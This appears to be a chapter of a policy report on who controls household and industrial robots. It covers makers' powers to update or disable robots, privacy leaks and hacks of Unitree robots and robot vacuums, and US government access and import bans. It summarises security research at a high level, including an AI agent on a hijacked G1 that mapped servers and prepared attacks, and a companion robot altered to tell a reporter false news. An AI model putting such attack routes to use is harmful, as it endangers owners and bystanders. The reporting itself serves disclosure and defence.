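An owner can refuse an update only if the software runs on the robot itself. If the language model that plans the chores runs on a server, the maker can replace it without the owner installing anything, and the robot may behave differently a minute later. Boston Dynamics has a similar power over the cloud version of Orbit, its software for managing a group of Spot robots. *Orbit Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2024) lets the company update the program to fix a serious bug or vulnerability without requiring the customer's agreement.

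Even an owner who is free to refuse an update would struggle to make an informed choice. A release note might mention better handling of glassware, but not whether the retrained network has also changed how the robot moves its arm near a toddler.

### What the published terms allow

The table shows what four makers have put in writing about their robots. "Missing" means that we had found no published term on the point by early December 2026.

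| | Spot (Boston Dynamics) | NEO (1X) | Unitree's robots | Optimus (Tesla) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend or disable | The maker may disable functions after weapon, illegal or home use | Missing | Users under sanctions may lose functions; closing the account ends use of the dogs; humanoids: missing | Missing; not yet on sale |
| Forbid uses | Weapons, intimidation, illegal or very hazardous purposes, unstructured home use | Anything except personal, domestic use; resale | Dogs: certain military uses and unauthorised modification; G1: a request to avoid dangerous changes | Missing |
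| Collect data | Usage figures, plus camera and sound logs if the owner sends them | Missing for the robot; the privacy policy covers the website and orders | Dogs: account and device data; humanoids: missing | Missing |
| Change features | Signed updates; urgent fixes to cloud Orbit | Missing; 1X advertises new abilities through updates | Dogs: changes to meet local laws; humanoids: missing | Missing |

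Boston Dynamics reserves the strongest powers of the four. If a customer uses Spot as a weapon, for an illegal purpose or for "unstructured use" in a home, the licence ends automatically and immediately, and the company may disable some or all of the robot's functions. A university that uses a discounted Spot for commercial work risks the same. The clause provides no warning period or appeal, so the robot might already have stopped working by the time a customer could dispute the decision. A court in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, would hear any lawsuit without a jury.

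The ban on home use has a reasonable basis, because Boston Dynamics designed Spot for industrial sites and warns against using it near children. Still, someone who used the $74,500 robot at home could lose the right to run it.

Spot's owners have more say over data. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, updated in January 2026, distinguishes two kinds. Performance metrics include how far the robot has walked and how often it has fallen, but no images or sound. Owners of the Enterprise model can turn them off, but owners of the Explorer model can't. Service logs can contain pictures and sound, and the owner decides whether to send them. But the logs are encrypted, so the owner can't read them before deciding. An owner who wants to keep pictures out must disable image logging beforehand.

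Spot can work without an internet connection, but Boston Dynamics requires owners to connect the control tablet periodically to the robot and then to the internet, so that the company receives diagnostic data. It promises to delete service logs after six months unless it still needs them for a repair or to improve the product. Product improvement is a broad exception, and the sale terms allow the company to use log data "in perpetuity" for both purposes.

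Unitree's documents are looser and harder to apply to a humanoid. In a disclaimer for its robot dogs, Unitree claims the final right to interpret the terms and to revise them without notice, and says it may adjust features to comply with local law. For the humanoids, Unitree's *G1 User Manual V1.0* asks users not to make dangerous modifications, and *Disclaimer and Safety Instructions*, from the distributor Legit, makes users fully responsible for how they use the robot and for the consequences. None of these documents expressly allows Unitree to disable a G1 because of what its owner does with it.

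Unitree relies more on its warranty. Under its *Terms & Policies*, free repairs don't cover damage from a fall on level ground, from a collision with a person or from programs that users write in developer mode. Opening the shell without permission ends the warranty. A laboratory with a G1 can therefore change far more of its robot's behaviour than a Spot owner can, but has to pay for repairs if its own programs damage the robot.

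1X's published documents cover only the time before delivery. They limit its liability to the $200 deposit and let the company transfer its rights and duties under the pre-order to anyone, while customers need written consent to transfer theirs. According to eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*, subscribers must also commit for six months, which comes to $2,994 at $499 a month. The Terms of Sale that buyers see when they pay presumably determine whether 1X may suspend a NEO and for what reasons, but a customer who has waited a year for a robot will probably not read them very critically.

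### A paintball gun, a used car and a children's robot

In February 2021 the art collective MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on a Spot robot it had bought and let people on the internet take turns steering it around a mock gallery. Boston Dynamics, which makes Spot, objected publicly before the event. The artists claimed that the company could disable their robot.

Perry's remarks eight months earlier make the claim plausible. He had said that a robot would eventually stop if the company didn't renew its licence. Letting a licence lapse is slower than using a switch that works at any moment, and the claim alone doesn't prove that the company had such a switch. The terms now let Boston Dynamics disable the robot immediately, although the company still needs some way to reach a robot that is offline.

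The dispute also shows why it matters who interprets the rules. MSCHF could say that a paintball gun in an empty gallery was art and hurt nobody, while Boston Dynamics could say that buyers had agreed not to put a gun on the robot. I think Boston Dynamics had the better reading of its terms. But a maker that can disable the robot can act without first winning that argument, even if its reading is the weaker one.

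Tesla has used its control over software for a purely commercial reason. A dealer bought a used Model S from Tesla at auction and sold it to a customer as a car with advanced driver-assistance features. Tesla then removed the features through software, on the grounds that the customer hadn't paid for them. It restored them after press reports in early 2020. The maker of a humanoid robot could likewise remove an ability, such as ironing, after the robot is resold.

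Owners can also lose the use of a robot when its maker shuts down. Embodied, a Californian company, sold Moxie, a small robot that talked with children and cost about $800. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round had failed. It said Moxie would stop working because its conversations ran on remote servers, which left parents to explain the loss to their children.

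Embodied then helped to provide OpenMoxie, a program that owners could run on a home computer in place of the company's server. The robots needed one more update from Embodied before they could connect to it, so owners still depended on the company to make the switch. A firm that had shut down overnight couldn't have sent the update.

If its maker closed, a NEO might keep working better than Moxie did. 1X (2026) says every NEO from its Californian factory has a powerful onboard computer that handles perception, reasoning and safety functions without relying heavily on the cloud. Without 1X, such a robot might still walk and do the chores it had learned. But it would lose updates and help from remote experts, the app might stop working, and the robot could fail at tasks that now depend on 1X's servers. An owner could test this by disconnecting the robot's Wi-Fi and 5G, if the controls allow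 it, and asking it to do a chore.

### The pledge against weapons

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree promised in an open letter not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. According to Boston Dynamics' *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities*, they did so because a few people had recently made makeshift attempts to arm robots that anyone could buy.

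The promise covers the robots and the software that makes them work. The companies also agreed not to help others add weapons, to review customers' intended uses when possible, and to look into technical features that would reduce the risk. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. The letter set up no inspector or penalty, so its force depends on what each company puts in its contracts and can enforce.

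On paper, Boston Dynamics has gone furthest in restricting how buyers use its robots. Customers may not use Spot to harm or intimidate any person or animal, and the company can end the licence of those who do. American police forces that buy the robot must publish a policy on its use before delivery, and their staff must take a training course.

Under Unitree's looser terms, buyers of its robot dogs promise not to use them for terrorism, for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for "any other military purposes that jeopardize national security and interests". A soldier could argue that this wording allows mounting a rifle on the robot, because doing so protects national security.

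In May 2024, footage of a joint exercise between China and Cambodia showed a rifle mounted on a robot dog that resembled a Unitree model. Unitree, which had pledged not to arm its robots, has denied selling to the Chinese military. If that is true, the company may have kept its promise while somebody else armed its product, perhaps after buying it through a dealer. The footage doesn't prove a breach, but it does show that the pledge couldn't stop robots like this from being armed. Tesla, Figure and 1X were not among the six original signatories.

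### Why makers want these powers, and why owners may not

Makers have a strong argument for automatic updates. Suppose 10,000 household robots share a fault that makes each of them fall once in 1,000 days on average. That is ten falls a day across all the homes. If the maker can repair every robot after one day, about ten falls will have happened. If it has to wait for owners, and a tenth of those who haven't yet installed the update do so each day, the expected total is

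10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100

The numbers are invented, but people do put off updates. Some of the extra ninety falls could injure someone who had no part in the decision, such as a visiting child.

Carmakers already repair vehicles through software updates. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States over its driver-assistance system and sent out the fix as an update, so owners didn't need to visit a garage. American regulators later opened an inquiry into whether the update had solved the problem.

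A maker could also use its remote powers against abuse by disabling a stolen robot or one that somebody had armed. This works best against careless offenders, since a person who plans to misuse a robot can keep it offline. The maker can more easily reach a robot whose honest owner leaves it connected, as the maker recommends.

The maker can use the channel that delivers repairs to send anything else it signs, which is a problem for owners. An update could lift 1X's block on cooking or block something else. A maker could move ironing to a more expensive subscription, or send more data from the house to its servers. It could also make a mistake, and a bad update that reaches 10,000 homes in a day does more damage than one that owners install gradually. A malicious update would be even worse. Makers can reduce the risk from mistakes by sending each version to a small group first.

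These arguments concern different changes, so they conflict less than they seem to. The risk of injury to other people justifies an urgent fix that the owner can't refuse for long, but it doesn't justify removing a working feature the owner has paid for, or making the robot depend on a server when its own computer could do the work. The published terms rarely make this distinction. Boston Dynamics does so in one place, by limiting its updates to cloud Orbit under that clause to fixes for serious bugs and vulnerabilities, but Positec's warning to mower owners applies to all updates.

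Disabling a humanoid also poses a danger that disabling an app doesn't, because the robot may be carrying a pan downstairs at the time. Even with a good reason, the maker should bring the robot to a controlled stop first, and should tell the owner beforehand unless somebody is in danger. The disabling clause in Spot's terms doesn't require a controlled stop or advance notice.

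## Intruders and undisclosed data transfers

A robot that its maker can update or a remote operator can drive has to accept commands from outside the house. If its software doesn't properly check where commands come from, a stranger can send them too. Data can also leave the house without the owner's knowledge, even when nobody has hacked the robot.

### Four ways in

An intruder can reach a connected robot through short-range radio, the home network, the owner's phone app, or the maker's cloud servers. The table shows what an intruder could gain from a serious flaw in each.

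| Way in | Where the intruder has to be | Powers at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range radio, usually the Bluetooth link for setting up the robot | nearby, such as in the next flat or on the pavement | all five, if the flaw gives control of the robot's main computer |
| Home network | on the same Wi-Fi, or in control of another device on it | to see, if the robot sends pictures unencrypted within the network; in bad cases all five |
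| Phone app | anywhere, with the owner's password or unlocked phone | to command, limit, stop and see, but not normally to change |
| Maker's cloud | anywhere | whatever the maker can do remotely, possibly to every robot it has sold |

An intruder who can change the software usually gains the other four powers too. Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher, gained full control of a Unitree G1 in 2026. According to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), Laflamme wrote that an attacker could spy through the robot's cameras and microphones, make it speak, tamper with its movement software and switch off its collision detection.

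Few robot flaws require an intruder to touch the machine. In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a database of published robot flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that outsiders could exploit 167 of the 255 flaws over a network, without logging in or needing the user to do anything. Only 127 had a confirmed fix. These counts cover known flaws, not attacks, and probably overrepresent the robots that researchers can afford to buy.

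### What the G1 sent every five minutes

In 2025, researchers took apart a Unitree G1, copied its files, analysed its programs and watched its network traffic. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes the work at length, and *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) gives a shorter account with some additional findings.

The robot connected to two outside servers within five seconds of starting up. It then sent a report every five minutes without telling the user. During a ten-minute recording on 9 September 2025, the reports contained the battery's condition, the robot's orientation, the force and temperature at each joint, and a list of running programs. The joint data can reveal when somebody in the household is using the robot.

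The two papers differ on whether the G1 also transmitted audio and visual data. The longer one lists both among the data the robot sent. The shorter one says the researchers could not confirm this in their limited inspection, though they found microphones recording continuously and software that could stream video to a cloud service.

The size of the reports doesn't settle the matter. Each was about 4.6 kilobytes, so a full day's reports would come to

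288 × 4.6 kB ≈ 1.3 MB

This is less data than many phone photos contain, and far too little for video. But Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also give a rate of about 1.03 megabits per second for the same connection, which is over 8,000 times what the reports would need and enough for compressed video. They don't explain the gap. The higher figure may describe a short burst, or the connection may have carried data they did not read. The evidence therefore shows that the G1 sent undisclosed status reports, but not that it sent video of its surroundings.

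1X tells its early buyers that it wants data from their homes, but the G1's users got no such notice. The researchers argue that this breaks European privacy law, though that is their own interpretation and not a court ruling.

They also judged the G1's security "the most mature we have observed in commercial robotics". It encrypts its configuration files, which they say the average robot does not. But they also found encryption keys that were identical in every unit, so anyone who extracted them from one robot could use them on the others. This contradicts their comparison table, which lists the G1 as having no such built-in secrets, and makes their praise hard to trust. If the praise is right, it mainly means that other robots are even less secure.

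Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the lead author, founded Alias Robotics, which sells robot security. The papers conclude that humanoids need AI-based defences, which his company develops. This is a reason to be cautious about the recommendation and about phrases such as "trojan horse", but not to doubt the recorded traffic. The researchers also ran Alias Robotics' AI agent on the G1's own computer, where it mapped Unitree's servers and prepared attacks on them. The researchers chose not to launch the attacks, so the test showed that a hijacked robot could be a base for attacking other computers, but not that the attacks would have worked.

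Unitree stopped answering the researchers after an initial exchange, according to Piacente's *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad pueden ser* (2026). IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) quotes from a statement the company posted on LinkedIn on 29 September 2025 about "security vulnerabilities and network-related issues". Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. The quoted passage doesn't mention the five-minute reports, so a G1 owner couldn't tell from it whether they would stop.

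### Unitree's flaws and repairs

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who co-wrote the shorter paper, had already found a remote-access service on Unitree's Go1, a robot dog from 2021. Anyone who came across its web interface could see where the dogs were and watch live video from those that were online, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). If the owner had not changed the default password, an outsider could also take full control. The two men tested this on each other's robots. They found that dogs at American universities, including MIT and Princeton, might have been vulnerable at some point.

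The US National Vulnerability Database lists the flaw as CVE-2025-2894 and describes it as an undocumented backdoor that gave complete remote control to the manufacturer and anyone with the right key. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reproduces the entry in *CVE-2025-2894* (2025).

Unitree rejected the word "backdoor". In a statement printed in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, it said hackers had illegally obtained a key belonging to an outside cloud provider. It added that the dogs were offline by default and very few were online. It changed the key on 24 March 2025 and shut the service down five days later. Unitree argued that it had hidden nothing because any user could log in with the default password and see the files. This is a poor defence, because the same password let outsiders steer the dog. Makris told Axios he couldn't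 say whether the cause was intent or sloppy programming.

Unitree also said that its newer robots were unaffected, but that claim was only about the Go1's service. In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre published a different flaw, in the Bluetooth setup of the Go2 and B2 dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, that gave anyone in radio range full control. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), all four models were affected because they share firmware, the basic software built into a device.

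The researchers warned that an infected robot could find others nearby and take them over. Their published demonstration only restarted the robot. They contacted Unitree in May and went public after it stopped replying in July, according to IEEE Spectrum. Publishing a flaw before there is a fix exposes owners to people who copy the attack, but Unitree did not promise repairs until nine days after the researchers went public.

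According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an outsider could also obtain the key material protecting Unitree's firmware updates, alter an update, and have a robot trust it. In February 2026, the problem appeared to affect the company's whole range, but nobody had published a way to get an altered update onto a robot. An intruder who found one could change the robot's software just as the maker can.

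Laflamme's attack, published in August 2026, worked on the G1 EDU and used both Bluetooth and the cloud. Unitree's servers would give a robot's secret key to anyone with a free account, without checking that they owned the robot. He showed that one G1 could pass the attack to another, though he tested this with only two robots in one room. The attack could plausibly spread this way through a laboratory or warehouse full of G1s, but it is much less likely to spread between homes while so few of them contain a humanoid.

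Unitree handled this report better. It added the missing ownership check within about two months and paid Laflamme a reward, which Paganini puts at $5,000 and Modern Robotics & A.I. at $6,700. The check ran on the company's servers, so it protected every owner at once. The faults inside the robot took longer to fix. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not verify that fixed firmware existed (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Unitree reportedly released fixed firmware on 1 September, but Laflamme has not tested it, and it helps only owners who install it.

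### Robots already in people's homes

The known cases of strangers taking over household robots involve vacuum cleaners. In May 2024, intruders hijacked at least three Ecovacs machines in American homes. They used one to chase a dog around a Los Angeles house while shouting abuse through its speaker, and another, in El Paso, repeated racial slurs until its owners unplugged it, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*.

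The third belonged to Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, who knew about the intruder only because the intruder made a noise. He changed his password, but the slurs started again and stopped only when he switched the machine off, PC Gamer reports. He then put it in the garage. His family had kept it near a bathroom his children used, and he worried about what its camera might have caught.

Intruders could also spy silently. Reporters from Australia's ABC, with the owner's consent, took photographs through an Ecovacs vacuum's camera from outside the building. *We hacked a robot vacuum, and could watch live through its camera* (Fell, 2024) reports that the company had not fixed the security problems despite a warning the year before.

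Researchers have since found flaws that exposed many more machines. In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, was trying to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a games controller when he found that its credentials also gave him access to thousands of others, including their cameras, microphones and floor plans, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. He reported the flaw instead of using it. DJI says it had found the problem itself in late January and fixed it with updates on 8 and 10 February. But DroneXL (2026) notes that DJI told The Verge the flaw was fixed, and that shortly afterwards Azdoufal showed he could still reach thousands of vacuums, including the Verge journalist's.

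In October, The Verge reported that Azdoufal had also reached the servers behind Eiliko, a small talking companion robot. According to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), he could read 13 million conversations, and over 31,000 of the user profiles belonged to children. An intruder may do harm even through a robot without arms, by making it say false things to people who trust it. Azdoufal altered a reporter's Eiliko so that it claimed the reporter's parents had died in a car accident.

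| Robot | Robots exposed | What researchers or reporters did | Known attacks on owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecovacs vacuums, 2024 | total unclear | photographed one consenting owner | at least three homes |
| DJI Romo vacuum, 2026 | nearly 7,000 in 24 countries | showed access to live machines, including a journalist's | none reported |
| Shark vacuums, 2026 | unknown; about 674,000 gave a relevant reply in one cloud region | controlled a second vacuum that the researcher had bought | none reported |
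| Eiliko companion, 2026 | about 68,000 | read conversations and altered one reporter's robot | none reported |

The Shark figure counts the vacuums the researcher saw on the network. Modern Robotics & A.I. stresses that the researcher did not hack them. SharkNinja, the maker, fixed the vulnerability on its servers in July 2026.

### Has anyone hijacked a humanoid at home?

As of early December 2026, there was no public record of an intruder taking over a humanoid robot in a home. The known takeovers are demonstrations by researchers, mostly on robots they owned or had permission to use. The lack of recorded cases in homes is weak evidence that the robots are secure, because hardly any humanoids do housework yet and an owner might never notice an intruder who only watched.

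A humanoid could do things that a vacuum can't, such as pick up a kitchen knife, so an intruder's power to command it matters more. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) reports on a staged test, shared at the robotics conference IROS 2026, in which a hacked robot stabbed a stand-in for a human hand.

An attacker may be able to make a legged robot fall without taking control of it, by delaying its communications. Sabouri (2026) writes in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, a survey of 130 publications on remotely operated four-legged robots, that a delay of 50 milliseconds can make such a robot miss a step on the stairs and fall. A two-legged robot has fewer legs to steady itself with, but it should cope better with a delay if its onboard computer handles all of its balancing.

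Only 15 of the publications provided direct evidence from four-legged robots. Much of the other evidence came from drones, cars and other machines, so the survey's conclusions are partly extrapolation. It found that protections for the radio link were already in use, while defences against tricking a robot's cameras or its operator's headset were still largely experimental. Those defences matter for NEO's Expert Mode because the operator sees the room only through the headset.

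### What an owner can do

Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree's users to connect their robots only to an isolated Wi-Fi network and to turn off Bluetooth. An isolated network keeps a hijacked robot from reaching the family's laptops, but if the network has internet access, the robot can still send data to its maker. Blocking Wi-Fi internet access would stop those transfers, but it would also stop updates and remote help. It would not be enough for a NEO, which has its own 5G connection.

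The maker can add two protections that an owner can't add without rewriting the software. "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum. The maker can give every robot its own keys, as Boston Dynamics does with Spot according to Sabouri, so that breaking into one doesn't give access to the others. It can also make the robot ignore new Bluetooth connections until somebody presses a button on its body, which would stop a stranger on the pavement from connecting.

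Anyone can use Swenson's solution. A robot that is switched off can't film or move, if the switch cuts power to its computer and radios rather than putting them to sleep.

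## What governments can order, forbid or take over

A government can order a robot's maker to hand over recordings or forbid it to sell the robot, without needing a flaw in the software as an intruder would. Clear statutes support some government powers over robots, but no court has considered others, including the power to make a company move a robot inside somebody's home.

### Recordings from inside the home

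American police can already obtain recordings from household devices. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires a warrant to search a home, and in *Riley v. California* (2014) the Supreme Court required one to search an arrested person's phone. If the recordings are on a company's server, police usually rely on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, under which a judge issues a warrant to the company, so the device's owner has no opportunity to refuse.

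According to a 2023 Politico report, Michael Larkin, a businessman in Hamilton, Ohio, voluntarily gave some footage to police who were investigating his neighbour. A judge then signed a warrant for recordings from more than 20 of Larkin's Ring cameras, some of them indoors, and Ring told him it had to comply.

The same Act allows a company to voluntarily give police recordings without a warrant if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. Amazon, which owns Ring, told a US senator in July 2022 that it had done this 11 times so far that year.

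Police with a warrant for a robot's recordings can get only what somebody has kept. In NEO's case, that probably means records of sessions with remote experts. If the recordings exist only on the robot, police have to seize it. It is unsettled whether a robot maker counts as a communications or storage provider under the 1986 Act. If it doesn't, police could still ask a judge for an ordinary search warrant.

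### Could a court make the maker move a robot?

No American court has decided whether a judge could order the maker of a suspect's humanoid robot to operate it remotely and search the suspect's desk. The nearest precedent, a dispute about a phone, ended without a ruling on the main question.

In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. Apple would have had to write software that removed the limit on guessing the passcode. The FBI could not do this alone, because the phone accepted only software carrying Apple's signature. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used that Act to make a telephone company help record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how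 closely the company was connected to the investigation, how great the burden was, and whether investigators could manage without its help.

Apple objected that the order would force it to weaken its own product, and estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay, and a week later it said it had got into the phone without Apple. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had already refused a similar order in a drug case. He held that the Act did not let courts give the government a power that Congress had considered but not granted. Neither the order against Apple nor the Brooklyn refusal binds other courts.

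An order to move a robot might be easier to justify in one respect, because a maker that already employs remote operators would only have to connect one, whereas Apple would have had to create new software. The burden would be small as long as the robot behaved as it does in any session. But to keep the search secret, 1X would also have to alter the software that controls NEO's ear lights, which is much closer to what Apple refused to do.

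In 2003 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against an order that made a company use its in-car assistance system to eavesdrop on passengers. The judges accepted that the wiretap statute could oblige such a company to help, but they rejected this order because the eavesdropping stopped the customer from using the emergency service. That reasoning would give a robot's owner little protection, since a robot can record a conversation while it does its chores.

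The Supreme Court also held in *Dalia v. United States* (1979) that police with a court order may enter premises secretly to plant a microphone. A prosecutor could argue that using a robot already in the room is less intrusive than breaking in. The maker could answer that its employee would be carrying out the search and might injure somebody, and that officers with a warrant can open the drawer themselves. I find this last point the strongest in an ordinary case, but it would be weaker if the police needed secrecy or if someone was holding a hostage. Until a court rules or Congress legislates, the power to move the robot is speculation.

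### The maker's home government

A robot's owner may live in one country while its maker must obey the government of another. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to help with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Intelligence agencies may ask companies for help, and anyone who obstructs the agencies' work can be detained for up to 15 days. The law also requires the agencies to respect people's lawful rights.

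Lawyers for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, argued in 2018 that the law did not authorise the state to order hidden access in equipment. Critics replied that a Chinese company could hardly contest such an order in court, even if the law was on its side. I think the critics are right about the practical risk. The law does impose a duty to cooperate, but it is speculation that the state would use it to reach a household robot abroad. By early December 2026, no case had become public of the Chinese government steering an exported robot or ordering a maker to do so. The G1 sends undisclosed reports to outside servers, so a channel for data exists, but this does not show that Chinese intelligence uses it.

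Owners outside the United States have a similar problem with American robots. The CLOUD Act of 2018 confirms that an American provider covered by the 1986 Act must hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. A judge in California could therefore issue a warrant for pictures of a kitchen in Berlin. The main difference is that an American company can fight an order openly in court, as Apple did.

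### American measures against foreign robots

Members of Congress have cited China's possible influence over its robot makers as a reason to keep Chinese robots out of the United States. In December 2025, a group of them urged the Pentagon to add Unitree to its list of companies that work with the Chinese military. Several broader measures followed, but by early December 2026 only one was restricting sales of new robots.

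| Measure | Whom it affects | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered List entry, July 2026 | Anyone who imports or sells a new model of foreign-made mobile robot | In force |
| American Security Robotics Act, March 2026 | Federal agencies and recipients of federal money | Proposed; no report of passage |
| GUARD Act, June 2026 | Makers from countries the US treats as adversaries | Proposed; the House put part of it in its defence bill |
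| Annual defence bill for 2027 | The Pentagon | Passed by the House; last reported in negotiation |
| Import proclamation, October 2026 | Trading partners and, later perhaps, importers | Trade talks; no tariffs |

The measure in force comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, a register of equipment it cannot authorise. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 requires the FCC to list equipment when national security agencies find that it poses an unacceptable risk. The agencies warned that hostile parties could "remotely commandeer" the robots or use them to watch Americans. The notice doesn't cite a case in which either has happened.

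The ban covers more than Chinese humanoids. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* explains that it applies to ground robots over 4.4 pounds that move about, sense their surroundings, connect to a network and can work at a distance from an operator. Some robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers meet that description. Whatever the maker's nationality, a robot counts as domestic only if it is manufactured in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its component cost, a threshold due to rise to 75% in 2029. Commercial off-the-shelf products are exempt from the components test.

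That exemption could matter to American makers. Global Times' *Proposal by some US lawmakers to ban govt use of Chinese humanoid* cites an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that parts for the second-generation Optimus would cost nearly three times as much without Chinese suppliers. A robot assembled in California from mostly Chinese parts might therefore qualify as domestic only if it counts as an off-the-shelf product, and a model that the public can't yet buy may not count as one.

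People who already own a foreign robot may keep using it, and shops may keep selling models that the FCC authorised before the ban, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). New models need an exemption. For example, Unitree unveiled its H2-X in October, so it would need an exemption to sell the robot in America unless the FCC had authorised that model before the ban.

The ban also gives Washington a say over who may change the software. The FCC's rules would have stopped makers from updating even robots the FCC had already authorised, leaving owners with known security flaws. Until at least 1 January 2029, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows software updates that protect consumers or keep the robots working. The waiver clearly covers a patch for the G1's Bluetooth flaw, but it may not cover an update that adds a new skill, such as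 ironing shirts.

Hardware is more restricted. An authorised model must stay identical to the version the FCC approved (Legal 500, *Covered List Roundup*, 2026). In October the FCC gave the chipmaker Intel a one-year waiver to alter transport robots in its factories, the first for robots. The commission has proposed making some of these exceptions permanent.

A maker can avoid the ban if the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, approves its robot. The maker must disclose its owners and suppliers and submit a plan to move production to the United States. Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robotic lawnmowers, and ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse robots, received the first approvals in September, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*. These approvals have no end date, but each company must keep to its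 production plan. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists five more in October, including one for a robotic floor cleaner made by Matic, a Californian company. None of the seven companies is a Chinese humanoid maker.

### Bills, tariffs and the Chinese reply

The FCC's ban doesn't restrict federal purchases, but the American Security Robotics Act would bar federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots from adversary countries. It would leave households free to use them. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, announced the bill on 26 March. It would let the armed forces and police study Chinese robots that cannot exchange data with China, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Push Bill to Ban Government Use of Chinese Robots* (2026). Fox News' *US targets Chinese robots over security fears* reports that the ban on operating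 the robots would begin a year after the bill became law.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, introduced the GUARD Act on 3 June. The bill would require security agencies to review humanoids and four-legged robots from adversary countries, and any robot not reviewed within a year would automatically go on the Covered List, according to Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports*. Moolenaar still wanted Congress to pass the bill after the FCC acted, arguing in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar on the FCC's Move to Block New Chinese Robots* (2026) that later administrations could not easily change a federal law. The current ban depends on findings that the executive branch could revise.

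On 22 July the House passed a defence bill containing part of Moolenaar's proposal. The bill would require the Pentagon to start deciding whether to ban Chinese robots nationwide (House Select Committee on China, *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA*, 2026). Section 163 would also stop the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoids linked to foreign adversaries (Chen, *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, 2026). The Senate failed in July to open debate on its own version. In late November, Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that the final text was still being negotiated, so the robot provisions could still be dropped.

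In September 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating robot imports under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. It found that the United States depended on foreign machines and that equipment from some foreign companies posed a cybersecurity risk, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026). On 28 October 2026 President Trump accepted the findings but ordered trade talks instead of tariffs. His officials must report on the talks by about 26 April 2027, according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026), and he may impose tariffs or quotas later.

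Chinese makers have said little in public. *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports* (Chen, 2026) reports that they were assessing the FCC ban in August. By early December, no detailed reply from Unitree or official Chinese statement on the ban had surfaced. The fullest response came from Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, and concerned the earlier Cotton–Schumer bill. He told Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that the security concerns were groundless and reflected American anxiety about Chinese competition, and that restrictions might hold back innovation in the United States.

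Xiang is partly right about the motive. The FCC's exemptions depend on plans to build factories in America, which has more to do with industrial policy than with whether a robot can spy. But the security concerns have some basis, because outside researchers have repeatedly taken control of Unitree's robots. A ban based on where a robot was made is a blunt response. It blocks a secure new robot from Sweden unless the Pentagon approves it, leaves insecure G1s in American laboratories, and sets no security test for a robot built in Ohio.

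### Police and military robots

Governments can also buy robots themselves. New York's police leased a Spot in 2020, gave it up in April 2021 after public protests, and announced plans in April 2023 to buy two for $750,000. In May 2023 the Los Angeles city council voted 8–4 to accept a Spot worth about $278,000 from a police charity, and required regular reports on its use. In March 2024 a man who had barricaded himself in a house on Cape Cod shot a Spot that the Massachusetts State Police had sent in. Officers would otherwise have had to search the house without knowing where he was.

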